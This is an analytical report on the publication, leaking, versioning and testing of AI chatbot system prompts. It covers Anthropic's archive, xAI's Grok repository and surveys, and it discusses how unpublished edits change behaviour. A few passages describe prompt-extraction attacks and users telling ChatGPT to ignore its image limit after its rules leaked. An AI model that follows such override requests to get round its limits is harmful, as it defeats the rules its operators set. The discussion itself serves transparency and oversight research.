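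Meta was therefore right that the January results don't describe its own app. But calling them "meaningless" goes too far, because they did describe what a developer would get from Llama 2 without adding safeguards. When Proof News repeated the API test in mid-March, 52% of the answers were inaccurate. The comparison with the apps is harder to interpret for OpenAI and Anthropic because the models also differed. The ChatGPT app ran GPT-3.5, whereas the API test had used GPT-4, and Claude 3 Sonnet was newer than the Claude model tested in January. Better answers in those apps could have come from different weights, the product layer or chance.

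Some of the coverage gave Meta grounds for its objection. *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* (Burke, 2024), an Associated Press report on the findings, blamed "popular chatbots" in its opening sentence for misleading voters, although the experts had rated answers from APIs.

Researchers who want to know what the public sees need to test the app, which is slower and sometimes legally uncertain. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours and warn that a company's terms of service may forbid automated use. They recommend that anyone publishing a benchmark score report how they accessed the model and in what setting. For an open-weight model, those details would have to include the host, chat template and sampling settings, since any of these can change the score.

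## Which system prompts are published, and what they leave out

Most companies don't publish their system prompts. When Wang and colleagues tested whether these prompts explain why apps and APIs answer differently, they had to rely on circulated copies that may have been incomplete. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety using evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that only Anthropic and xAI disclose the system prompts of their deployed models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had named the same two companies in November.

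| Company | Publishes its chat app's system prompt? | Publishes a detailed description of intended behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with dates, since August 2024 | Yes, Claude's constitution |
| xAI | Yes, since May 2025; last known update December 2025 | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, the Model Spec |
| Google DeepMind | No | No |
| Meta | No | Promised |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No | No |

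OpenAI's Model Spec, at about 28,000 words, describes the behavior the company trains for, but it doesn't show which instructions ChatGPT receives today. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are supposed to provide the system prompt in a "Model Report". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed, but none of them publishes its prompts.

The pattern is partly reversed for coding agents. Willison notes with regret that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. But outsiders can read the base instructions of OpenAI's Codex, and Willison quoted from the GPT-5.5 version in April 2026. xAI released the code of Grok Build, including its prompts, on July 15, 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that the release came a day after users discovered that the program could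 upload entire directories to xAI's cloud storage. xAI had also begun publishing Grok's chat prompts in response to an incident.

### Has xAI kept its repository current?

In April 2026, Anthropic was the only company known to be publishing current system prompts for its chat products. xAI's repository was still online, but xAI had apparently not updated it for about four months. Because of that repository, the claim in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish these prompts was not literally true.

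Three records show xAI's updates to its published prompts slowing. In autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page dated the latest change to September 2. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gives December 2025. At the end of May 2026, the *grok-prompts* entry on SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, listed the last edit as six months old. The entry also describes the repository as "actively updated", and the index describes xAI's releases as regular, but the dates they give contradict these descriptions. Whether xAI resumed updates after early June is unknown.

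xAI probably changed Grok's prompts while the repository went without edits, since it edited the published prompts at least four times in ten days in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute lists the repository's contents as prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok bot and the "Grok Explain" feature, plus text that xAI places before requests to its API. The list omits Grok 4.1, the model that the index assessed, though Grok 4.1 may use the Grok 4 prompt. It also omits the personas whose prompts Grok's website accidentally exposed.

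In July 2025, Willison called xAI's manual process for updating the repository "clearly not adequate" and recommended automatically publishing each new prompt when xAI deployed it. With a manual process, the public copy can fall behind because an employee forgets to update it.

### What a dated archive reveals

Anthropic opened its archive of system prompts in August 2024 with those for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all dated July 12. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the company promised to add future changes. These first prompts already included corrections for annoying habits, such as an instruction that Claude 3.5 Sonnet never begin an answer with "Certainly".

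By June 2026 the archive held 25 dated prompts for 13 models, according to the Future of Life Institute, so about half of the prompts replaced an earlier one for a model of the same name. Someone who notices a change in Claude's answers can check whether Anthropic edited the core prompt around that time.

Willison compared the Opus 4.6 prompt, dated February 5, 2026, with the Opus 4.7 prompt, dated April 16, and found that Anthropic had greatly expanded the section on child safety. Anthropic had also told Claude not to give precise diet or exercise guidance to users who show signs of disordered eating, allowed it to decline to give one-word answers to contested questions, and told it to attempt a task before asking about minor details. If Opus 4.7 asked a user fewer questions than Opus 4.6 had, the new prompt, the new weights, or both could have been the cause.

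Anthropic also deleted several lines. One stated that Donald Trump was president, because Opus 4.6 might otherwise have denied it. The newer model's reliable knowledge extended to January 2026, so the line was no longer necessary. Another banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison wrote that Anthropic presumably dropped the ban because the new model no longer overused them. In September the ban appeared in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, so at least one later model probably still overused the words.

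The archive gives the wording and date of each edit but not the reason for it. For example, Fable 5.1's prompt gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics, within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic. Willison doubts this was a coincidence. The timing supports him, but Anthropic could have been preparing the section for months.

Until at least May 2026, Anthropic kept all the prompts on one page and marked changes between versions in bold. By September it had moved to an index with a separate page for each model. Readers can also download each page as plain text, so software can easily compare versions. Willison built a public collection that checks for new prompts daily and shows every edit. He uses an OpenAI model to summarize the changes, mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize instructions that might influence its own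 opinions. He also used the archive to establish that Fable 5.1's prompt was the first to link to websites other than Anthropic's, and all three of those sites give advice on drug safety.

### What the archive leaves out

The archive covers what Anthropic calls the "core" system prompts of its website and mobile apps. Anthropic doesn't publish the further instructions that the software adds depending on which features are switched on.

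Unpublished blocks can make a comparison of published prompts misleading. Fable 5's prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. Fable 5.1's published prompt does not mention ending conversations, but the model could still describe a detailed procedure for doing so, which it attributed to an unpublished block. That attribution may be wrong, since the model could have learned the procedure in training. If it is right, Anthropic did not drop the rule, as the published prompts suggest, but moved it to the unpublished block.

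The archive also omits tool descriptions. Willison listed 23 tools in the Claude app for Opus 4.7, including web search, weather, maps and recipe display. A tool description can work as an instruction, as in the complaint about Claude Code's Read tool, so the archive is missing text that can affect Claude's behavior.

### Published and leaked prompts compared

*Configuration, Not Conscience* estimates how much text is missing. In June and July 2026, the researchers merged four community collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors, or 370 after removing near-duplicates. Anthropic's archive supplied 31 of the 407, and the rest were leaks or reconstructions.

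The researchers wrote a simple program that split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and sorted them by function, based on the words in them. Across the whole set, instructions about tools made up 58% of the words and safety policy made up 5.4%. Of the 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about using tools and 56 were about harmful content.

For five Claude models, the set contained both the official prompt and a leaked one:

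| Model | Words in the published prompt | Words in the leaked prompt | Published text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

The last column measures how much of the official wording reappears in the leak. Let G(o) be the set of all five-word sequences in the official prompt and G(l) the same for the leaked one. The overlap is

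C = |G(o) ∩ G(l)| / |G(o)|

One altered word can break up to five sequences, so C falls quickly. If one word in 20 differed at random, C would be about 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the 76% for Opus 4.7 could come from two nearly identical texts. For Sonnet 4.6, about one word in six would have to differ, so that leak may come from another version or be a poor copy.

Safety policy made up 34.5% of the words in the published prompts and 8.9% in the leaked ones, while tool instructions made up 17.1% and 57.2%. The leaked prompts are so much longer that, by a rough estimate, they still contain more safety text. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives about 1,060 words on safety in a published prompt and about 1,800 in a leaked one, compared with about 530 and 11,600 words on tools. If the leaks are accurate, someone who reads only the published prompts will overestimate the share of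 Claude's prompt that concerns safety and still miss some of the safety instructions.

The main uncertainty is whether the leaks are accurate. Four of the five contain most of the published text, but there is no official version to check the other 17,000 or so words against. A second copy from another collection would help, but 341 of the 407 files have none.

The shares for safety and tools are also rougher than the word counts. The researchers tested their program on 48 blocks, six from each category it had assigned, and it was right about 35 of them, or 73%. It was right about four of the six blocks in safety policy and four of the six in tools. An automated procedure judged these answers, and no human independently checked them. Errors of this size could change the shares considerably, though they would have to be very lopsided to explain the whole gap between 17.1% and 57.2%. The prompt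 lengths don't depend on the program, but all five pairs come from one company, so the sixfold difference may not apply to others.

### How fast the prompts change

The official prompts also reliably show how much text Anthropic edits. Across 12 successive prompts for Claude Sonnet models, Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words between one prompt and the next, counting each replaced word as both a removal and an addition. The average for Opus models was 1,424 words. These are large edits for prompts that now run to about 3,000 words. By the Future of Life Institute's count, the 12 Sonnet prompts belong to five models, so the model name stayed the same in seven of the 11 revisions.

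A chain of leaked Claude prompts over a similar period gives a very different figure, 15,049 words per step. In the largest step, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the leaked text gained 16,946 words and lost 9,959. Most of the added words concerned tools, but Willison believed the app's list of tools had not changed between those two models. Anthropic may have rewritten the same tools' descriptions. Or one copy may have come from a session with more features switched on, or have captured more of the prompt. For this reason, *Configuration, Not Conscience* does not treat leaked chains as histories of what companies deployed. The same caution applies to its figures for ChatGPT (9,632 words per step) and Grok (1,940), which come from leaked or reconstructed copies.

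### Checking whether a published prompt is in use

Even an official prompt may differ from the one the app is running. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) addresses this problem. A tester could also use the method that Gao and colleagues applied to hosts of open-weight models, comparing the app's answers with those the same model gives through the API with the published prompt.

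An app and an API model given the app's published prompt are rarely set up identically. Claude's apps add unpublished instructions and tools, so a sensitive test would probably find a difference even if the published core prompt were accurate. A more useful test compares two candidate prompts. For example, Anthropic's archive has prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 15, 2025, and January 18, 2026. A tester could run both through the API, find questions the model answers differently under each, and check which answers are closer to the app's.

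Suppose the model declines a request in 18 of 20 tries under the newer prompt and in 3 of 20 under the older one, while the app declines it in 17 of 20. If the app's true rate were 15%, as under the older prompt, 17 or more refusals would be almost impossible, so the app is very probably running the newer instruction, unless an unpublished block contains a similar one.

A single answer can sometimes indicate that a published instruction is in use. Fable 5.1's published prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes the character as Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, he got the same offer in almost the same words. A model that had never encountered the example would be very unlikely to choose that animal, so the answer is strong evidence that the passage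 was in use, though few instructions produce such recognizable answers.

These tests can confirm that a published line is active more reliably than they can rule out additional text. On July 8, 2025, for example, a tester could have confirmed that the @grok bot's published lines were active and still missed the three unpublished lines that xAI later blamed.

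## The arguments for and against publishing system prompts

Outsiders can test whether a published prompt is the one in use, but most companies don't publish theirs. Scott Alexander, a blogger, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argue in *Make The Prompt Public* (2025) that all companies should. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, published the piece soon after Grok's "white genocide" replies.

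### What publication offers

Alexander and Kokotajlo mainly worry that someone will use system prompts to steer users. They argue that the system prompt is the easiest place for an employee to slant an AI's answers, and that nobody could do so unnoticed if everyone could read it. Subtle edits worry them more than clumsy ones like the one in May 2025. For example, a future Grok might guide X users toward favorable opinions of Musk without seeming to. Because OpenAI was considering advertising in ChatGPT at the time, Alexander and Kokotajlo also imagine a sad user asking for reassurance and ChatGPT suggesting that they ask a psychiatrist about a particular brand of antidepressant.

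The February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, which shielded Musk and Trump, supports the argument for publishing prompts. xAI had not published the prompt, but Babuschkin said the company left it unprotected because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do", The Independent reported. An X user known as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of the new line, according to VentureBeat. Outsiders therefore caught a change made by an insider that, according to eWeek, xAI's code reviewers had missed, although the line may have been in use for several days by then.

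A company willing to take more time could train the same slant into its model, as Alexander and Kokotajlo concede. They therefore also ask companies to publish the "spec", the document that sets out the values a company trains for. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the company released its first spec to be more open about how it shapes its models and "to start a public conversation". Alexander and Kokotajlo think specs will matter more as AI becomes more powerful. If a spec required a superhuman AI to obey the company's chief executive even against its ethical rules, publishing it would give other people a chance to object.

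A company could publish one prompt or spec and use another. Alexander and Kokotajlo answer that regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that laws protecting whistleblowers would make such lies riskier. These deterrents would do less to stop a company from neglecting to update what it publishes, because an outdated file is not obviously a lie. xAI's repository apparently went about four months without an update.

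Users can also learn from published prompts whose instruction caused a behavior. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a 2026 study of users' views, warns that people may attribute behavior to a model's nature when a prompt causes it. It cites Anthropic's published prompts, which within months went from permitting creative writing on sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic content. A novelist whose request Claude declined after the change could learn from the archive that Anthropic had changed the rule. But in a product with several layers of instructions, an app's published prompt would not reveal the model provider's rules above it.

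Publishing system prompts lets researchers repeat tests. Neumann and colleagues note in *Prompt Governance?* that frequent edits make it hard to reconstruct which version of a prompt was active at a given time. A dated archive largely solves that problem, and The New York Times could not have replayed Grok's prompts without one. But a replay covers only the published text and may be impossible once the company has retired the model.

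Alexander and Kokotajlo expect publishing system prompts to discourage bad edits as well as expose them. xAI is a counterexample, since it was already publishing its prompts in July 2025 when it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Publishing prompts probably deters an employee acting without permission more than a company doing what its owner wants. It is little deterrent even to the employee if someone has to update the public copy by hand, because an unauthorized edit won't appear there automatically.

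### The case for secrecy

Companies that keep their prompts secret have said less about their reasons than their critics have. *Who Controls the Conversation?* quotes Microsoft's workshop material for developers, which has the model "respectfully decline" requests for its instructions because they are "confidential and permanent", but doesn't explain why they should be. Neumann and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec for one reason, protecting proprietary information, and list two others, preventing attacks and preserving safety rules.

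A good prompt can take months of trial and error, so a company may not want to give it to competitors. But competitors can already read leaked copies. The most popular collection used in the user study had 65,900 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in July 2025. Copying a prompt also may not help much, because its effects often change from one model to another. The commercial argument for secrecy is stronger for small app developers. A company that sells a language tutor built on a rented model may own little of value apart from its prompt, whereas OpenAI also owns its models' weights.

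Leaks help competitors more than the public, because a competitor can use a good idea from an inaccurate copy, while someone who wants to hold a company to its instructions needs the exact text. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, July 2025) relayed a report that xAI's most expensive version of Grok would not show its instructions. Willison later added two innocent explanations, but outsiders could not tell which was right. The app might have failed to display the tags in the prompt, or the model might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

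When Anthropic began publishing its prompts, some people in the industry warned that attackers could study them for weaknesses, according to the trade publication ITPro. Peter van der Putten, who directs an AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, replied that people should not overestimate the risks or the importance of the system prompt. A small example supports both sides. Schwartz reports in *ChatGPT just (accidentally) shared all of its secret rules* that after ChatGPT disclosed its instructions to a user, others told it to ignore the limit of one image per request, and it produced several. The disclosed text helped them get around a rule, but the rule was minor, and a limit in the image software would have held regardless of what users had read.

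Secrecy also provides weak protection. Neumann and colleagues found consistently high success rates in studies of prompt extraction, so a company must assume that some attackers know its rules. The case for secrecy is stronger for specific dangerous facts. Alexander and Kokotajlo accept that a company should not publish a list of the most dangerous bomb-making techniques, even if the list exists only to tell the model what to avoid.

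Publishing system prompts may also reveal products before their launch. A company can usually avoid this by publishing each instruction when it takes effect, because users have the feature by then. That doesn't work for a trial with a small group, where the company might prefer to wait a few weeks before publishing. But a delay that long would also hide an unauthorized edit until it no longer mattered.

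Another objection is that readers will mistake operational text for a statement of values. In a possible example from the user study, participants read the line "You should resist the user's instructions but always listen to them", which the researchers had classed as protecting a chatbot's instructions from tampering. One participant objected that it would take away "the user's autonomy and agency". Both readings are reasonable because the line doesn't say which instructions the chatbot should resist. A note on the line's purpose would make clear which was intended. *Who Controls the Conversation?* proposes "prompt cards" that would explain what each prompt is for and why the company wrote it.

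The most serious objection to publishing system prompts is that a company can move a contested instruction out of the published prompt. Moving it into training takes weeks or months, and more employees are likely to know about it, so publication still makes it harder to change a product's behavior quickly and secretly, though it can't prevent slower changes. Publication doesn't offer this protection when the company uses filters or injected instructions instead, because it can change those as quickly as the prompt. For example, the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were never in its published prompts.

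Companies could also publish the instructions their software injects. Willison found files in OpenAI's Codex containing the text that the software adds at the end of a turn to keep the agent working toward a goal or within a budget. Filters are harder to publish because people can't read a classifier's weights, even if they can read its policy, and they need its error rates to interpret its threshold.

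### What users want to see and control

*Who Controls the Conversation?* surveyed 109 adults from 19 countries, recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. All were fluent in English and had used conversational AI. Over half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, about two-thirds had a university degree, and 44% used AI at least daily. Only 11.9% did not know that system prompts existed.

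The researchers first explained system prompts using lines from those of Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Participants then divided 100 points among possible benefits and another 100 among possible risks, rated examples of prompt text, and chose which values should guide prompt design. Finally, they answered questions about transparency and control.

Of 109 participants asked whether they wanted insight into system prompts, 67.9% said yes, 21.1% said it depended on the situation and 11% said no. Some of those who said it depended wanted to see the prompt when the AI gave legal, medical or financial advice, or when it refused a harmless request. Participants also judged eight general arguments against transparency. The argument about security risks seemed valid to 72.5% of them, and the one about potential misuse to 57%. At least 67 participants therefore wanted transparency in at least some situations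 and also saw security risks as a valid argument against it.

The 97 people who had not ruled out transparency chose when they wanted it and in what form:

| Moment | Share who chose it | Of these, full text | Of these, summary of the whole | Of these, notice of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 59.8% | 27.6% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| On demand, in settings | 54.6% | 47.2% | 15.1% | 1.9% |
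| When the system changes | 54.6% | 17.0% | 15.1% | 28.3% |
| When switching models | 49.5% | 20.8% | 25.0% | 18.8% |

Of the 333 choices that participants made across eight moments, 27% were for the full prompt and 23% were for a summary. The paper's table of key findings mislabels these figures as shares of participants. The breakdown by moment is more useful because it shows that people who look for the prompt in the settings often want all of it, whereas people using an app that has just changed more often want a notice.

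78.9% of participants wanted some influence over the prompt, but only nine people (8.3%) wanted to edit it freely. More people preferred to set preferences without writing the prompt (20.2%), choose among preset options (14.7%) or let the prompt adapt automatically (13.8%). One participant did not want "to act as a developer for the AI".

These numbers describe what people say they want, and someone who asks for the full text may never open it. The survey's introduction may also have increased the demand for transparency. Its example of a prompt about values was Grok's line on politically incorrect claims, which probably made hidden instructions seem more worrying than a line about formatting would have. With 109 participants, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way on the 89% who wanted some transparency. The survey is good evidence that frequent AI users object to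 complete secrecy, but it can't show how much security or convenience they would give up to end it.

### Partial disclosure and the edit of May 14, 2025

Several proposals fall between secrecy and full publication. They can be tested against Grok's "white genocide" episode, in which xAI did not confirm an unauthorized 3:15 a.m. edit to the system prompt until the following night. With a useful measure in place, people outside the company would have learned of the edit within hours.

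| Measure | If staff must report the edit | If software reports it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to auditors or evaluators only | Probably not exposed | Exposed to them, if someone is watching |
| Publication with redactions | Probably not exposed | Exposed, unless the edit is in a redacted passage |
| Change log without full text | Probably not exposed | Time exposed, but not the wording |
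| Notice to affected users | Probably not exposed | Change exposed, but not the wording |

Automating disclosure matters more than which measure a company chooses, because an employee who evades review is unlikely to report the edit. Publishing the full prompt by hand would have failed in the same way, so Willison's advice to publish automatically also applies to the partial measures.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, evaluators receive the system prompt with other material about a model. Neumann and colleagues point out that the code requires neither a change log nor a new evaluation when the prompt changes. An evaluator with a copy from April 2025 would not have learned about the edit in May. A live feed could have alerted an evaluator who read it in the middle of the night or had software to flag politically charged text. Disclosure to evaluators is suited instead to checking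 a prompt that the company can't safely publish.

Alexander and Kokotajlo propose that companies redact dangerous material, explain why, and have outside experts confirm that the redacted passage contains nothing else of concern. An insider could still add an instruction to the passage after the experts had approved it. To make such a change detectable, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden text, a short code that changes whenever the text does. A new hash without a new approval would show that someone had changed the passage without review, while keeping its contents secret. With that addition, automatic publication with redactions would have exposed the May edit almost as well as full publication, since an instruction about South African politics doesn't obviously belong in a list of dangerous techniques.

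*Who Controls the Conversation?* recommends change logs that record what changed, when, why, who approved it, the expected effects and a plan for undoing the edit. Even if the log left out the prompt's text, an automatic entry for 3:15 a.m. on May 14 with no approval, combined with the replies people could see on X, would have pointed to an unauthorized edit the same day. The entry would have been much less useful for a subtle edit, because there would have been no strange replies to connect it with.

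Notices reach people who would never look at a repository, but users would soon ignore them if every correction triggered one. Information overload was among the main personal reasons participants gave against transparency. Notices in the app would also have missed many of the people affected in May, who read the bot's replies in other people's threads. A label on each reply showing the prompt's version number would have reached them.

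All these measures depend on where the software records the text. Alexander and Kokotajlo mention a suggestion that the May instruction came through a peripheral tool, which would make publishing the prompt "a red herring". If the software records only the prompt file, an insider can add an instruction somewhere else. xAI's old code did this by accident in July. To catch such additions, the software would have to record everything it sends to the model except users' words and data.

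### Can a published prompt mislead?

Neumann and colleagues warn that governing AI through its prompts can create a "false sense of control". Their warning is aimed at policymakers who assume they can tell from the text what a company intends and what the model will do. For example, a company might add "Be politically neutral" to its prompt and show it to a government customer, who may consider the matter settled even if the model's answers are no more neutral than before. Neumann and colleagues call this a "compliance illusion".

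The evidence supports the argument that people can't reliably predict a model's behavior from its published system prompt. Tests by McCauley and colleagues showed that how well models follow a system prompt varies with the model and the rule. In the New York Times replay, edits to Grok's prompt moved some answers on social issues to the left, which nobody could have predicted from reading the edits. And if xAI's account of the July 2025 posts is right, reading the prompt made many people confident about the wrong cause.

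The warning applies to using a prompt as proof that a model behaves well. It applies much less to using a prompt to detect an edit, because an instruction can be worth exposing even if the model ignores it. The instruction an employee added to Grok's prompt in February 2025 only partly worked, so testing Grok's answers alone might have missed the edit, but anyone who read the prompt could see what the employee had tried to do.

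Neumann and colleagues want disclosure of system prompts to be a starting point, accompanied by records of each version and tests of how the model behaves. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders run some of those tests, as the replay of Grok's prompts showed.

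## Why version records miss these changes

A published system prompt covers one part of a product. To detect other changes, users and developers mostly rely on version records, such as the model name, the provider's release notes and the identifiers an API returns. A model name refers at most to the weights θ, so the other seven entries of the configuration can change while the name stays the same.

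### What identifiers and change logs cover

Many APIs offer both a moving alias, such as "gpt-4o", and dated identifiers, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalog of common faults in software built on language models, lists relying on an alias as a fault because the weights, prompts and filters behind it can change without notice. With a dated identifier, the weights should stay the same, but the prompts and filters can still change.

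Researchers disagree about what counts as a version change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, "without any version change". *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) says the 2023 ChatGPT comparison explicitly used different versions. Both descriptions can be right, because a developer who called the model by its alias would have moved to the new version without changing any code.

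In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what nine companies disclose about the models they offer through their own APIs. All nine use versioned identifiers, but only five document one that will not change, and only two list the dated version each alias currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months.

Eight of the nine companies keep a public change log. The logs cover launches and prices in detail, but only three describe changes in an existing model's behavior, according to the paper's scores (the paper's text gives four), and two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. The audit covers only what outsiders can see, and some companies may keep fuller records internally.

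OpenAI's API also returns a code called `system_fingerprint`, which represents the "backend configuration" the model runs with, according to the company's documentation, as quoted in the OpenAI developer forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*. Developers can notice backend changes that might affect answers by using the code with a fixed seed, which makes random sampling more repeatable. Microsoft's API reference gives the same advice and warns that a fixed seed does not guarantee identical results.

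In the forum post, a developer sent four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo and got one fingerprint three times and another once. Several backends were apparently running the model at the same time, so a new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has changed anything. In another post, *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*, a developer found the field empty for a date-stamped version of GPT-4. Both posts describe older models, but they illustrate how little a developer can infer from an unexplained fingerprint.

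| Record | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | A product line | Which weights it refers to today, and everything else |
| Dated identifier | Weights | Prompts, tools, settings, routing and filters |
| API change log | Launches and prices; sometimes behavior | Most behavior changes under an existing name |
| App release notes | New features and models; some defaults | Some prompt edits, such as Claude Code's word limit |
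| `system_fingerprint` | Whether two answers came from the same backend configuration | What differs, and whether it matters |
| API fields naming the model that answered | Fallback | The version and threshold of the classifier that caused it |

A coding agent also has its own version number, which covers more than the model's because the program includes much of the prompt and the tool descriptions. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and intercepted the first request each release sent to its main model. The instructions or tool definitions changed between consecutive releases 29% of the time.

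Claude Code 2.1.69, the release right after the one that lowered the default reasoning effort, replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding the other tools. This cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day later. A developer who had recorded only the model name would have no record of either change. Recording the release number may not be enough either, because the text the agent sends can also depend on a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off).

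### Why edits go unrecorded

In a large product, separate teams may manage the model, the prompt, the filters and the app, each with its own release process. For example, LinkedIn's engineers ship prompt changes as configuration updates, so a log of code releases would not contain them. Paixão and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions can also come from a software package outside its own code. So even if each part has an accurate log, nobody may have a complete list of what produced a given answer.

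Edits to text also look too small to announce. When a new release of a coding agent changed its instructions or tools, the median edit altered 0.6% to 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent. The word limit in Claude Code was a single line, yet it contributed to worse code. Neumann and colleagues add that providers often edit prompts ad hoc to fix a problem, which probably leaves little time to document the edit.

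Many changes have no single date because they reach some users before others. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), which draws on 20 interviews, lists closed beta releases and A/B tests (trials that give different users different versions) among the ways teams collect feedback. Suppose a company gives a new prompt to 5% of users and their success rate falls by 10 percentage points. The overall rate falls by only half a point, so the company may not notice the decline. If the release notes mention the prompt only when everyone gets it, the date will be wrong for the users who got it earlier.

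Some of the injected text and memory (m), such as stored memories and saved preferences, belongs to one person. A public log can't list it without exposing private information, so the log's record of m will always be incomplete.

### How open-source developers record prompt edits

Companies mostly keep their internal logs private, but anyone can read the history of an open-source project. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) took an existing collection of prompts in Python projects on GitHub and kept projects with at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity. They followed the files up to August 1, 2024, and found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 projects. They counted 1,463 edits because some prompts had changed in several ways at once.

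| Kind of edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Adding content | 30.1% |
| Changing the meaning of existing content | 25.5% |
| Rewording without changing the meaning | 17.4% |
| Removing content | 8.8% |
| Formatting | 7.9% |
| Correcting spelling or grammar | 4.9% |
| Replacing text with a variable | 2.3% |
| Reordering | 2.0% |
| Unclear | 1.1% |

The additions, removals and changes of meaning made up 64.4% of the edits, and most of them concerned rules and constraints for the model. Developers rarely recorded them in commit messages, the notes that accompany a saved change. Only 204 of 931 messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Only the other 62, or 6.7% of the total, gave any detail about what had changed or why. A language model picked out the 204 messages, so the exact count is uncertain.

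Some edits contradicted the rest of the prompt. In one project, a developer edited an instruction about writing code in chunks, reducing the chunk size from 400 lines to 150, but left a later line that asked for "the next 400 lines". The researchers confirmed 15 such contradictions.

They also tried to check whether the edits had worked, but only seven of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could run. The edit had the intended effect in four projects, no effect in two and an unintended effect in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often prompt edits fail. The more informative result is that the researchers had no practical way to check what the edit had done from the repositories of the other 94 projects.

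More recently, Paixão and colleagues studied four open-source coding agents and traced changes in their instructions and tools to 496 sets of edits. In 48% of these, the developers explained why the text sent to the model had changed. In another 42%, they explained only the accompanying code change, such as a new feature. This looks better than the 2024 result from Tafreshipour and colleagues, but that study covered only commit messages, while Paixão and colleagues also read review discussions and linked issues. Developers gave reasons for 24 sets of edits that changed rules on permissions and hard-to-reverse operations, and cited safety in only two.

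Developers can lose track of their own prompts too. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) found that 52.1% of prompt repositories keep several prompts in one file without categories or tags. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) found that developers had trouble recalling earlier versions of their prompts, and one mentioned "hundreds of prompts".

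### Why tests can miss a change

Companies tend to test the parts they expect to change. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that developers of AI agents still rely mainly on conventional regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken working software. They are much less systematic about testing an agent's behavior over several steps.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of test cases that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt template, the retrieval method or the document collection changes. The results also help a company document why it accepted an update or rolled it back. But the list of triggers omits reasoning effort, routing and filter thresholds, so a new default like the one in Claude Code would not start a test.

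Even when a company tests a change, an average can hide it, as it would have hidden the opposing shifts in Grok's political answers. For this reason, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks individual test questions through successive prompt revisions. A refusal rate can likewise stay at 10% across 1,000 test requests after an edit, even if the assistant now answers 50 requests it used to refuse and refuses 50 it used to answer.

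*RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic that would reveal this. Let g_t(x) be the type of outcome that version t of a system gives for request x, such as an answer or a refusal. The drift between two versions is the probability that the outcomes differ:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

In the example, D is 100/1,000, or 10%, although the refusal rate has not changed. *RADE* acknowledges that the statistic can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same.

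Chance can also produce drift. Suppose the 100 refusals come from 200 borderline requests that the assistant refuses half the time. Two runs of the unchanged version will then disagree on about 100 of them (200 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100), so D is again 10%. A company would have to run the old version at least twice to learn how much disagreement is normal. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet settled which variation is acceptable and which is a regression.

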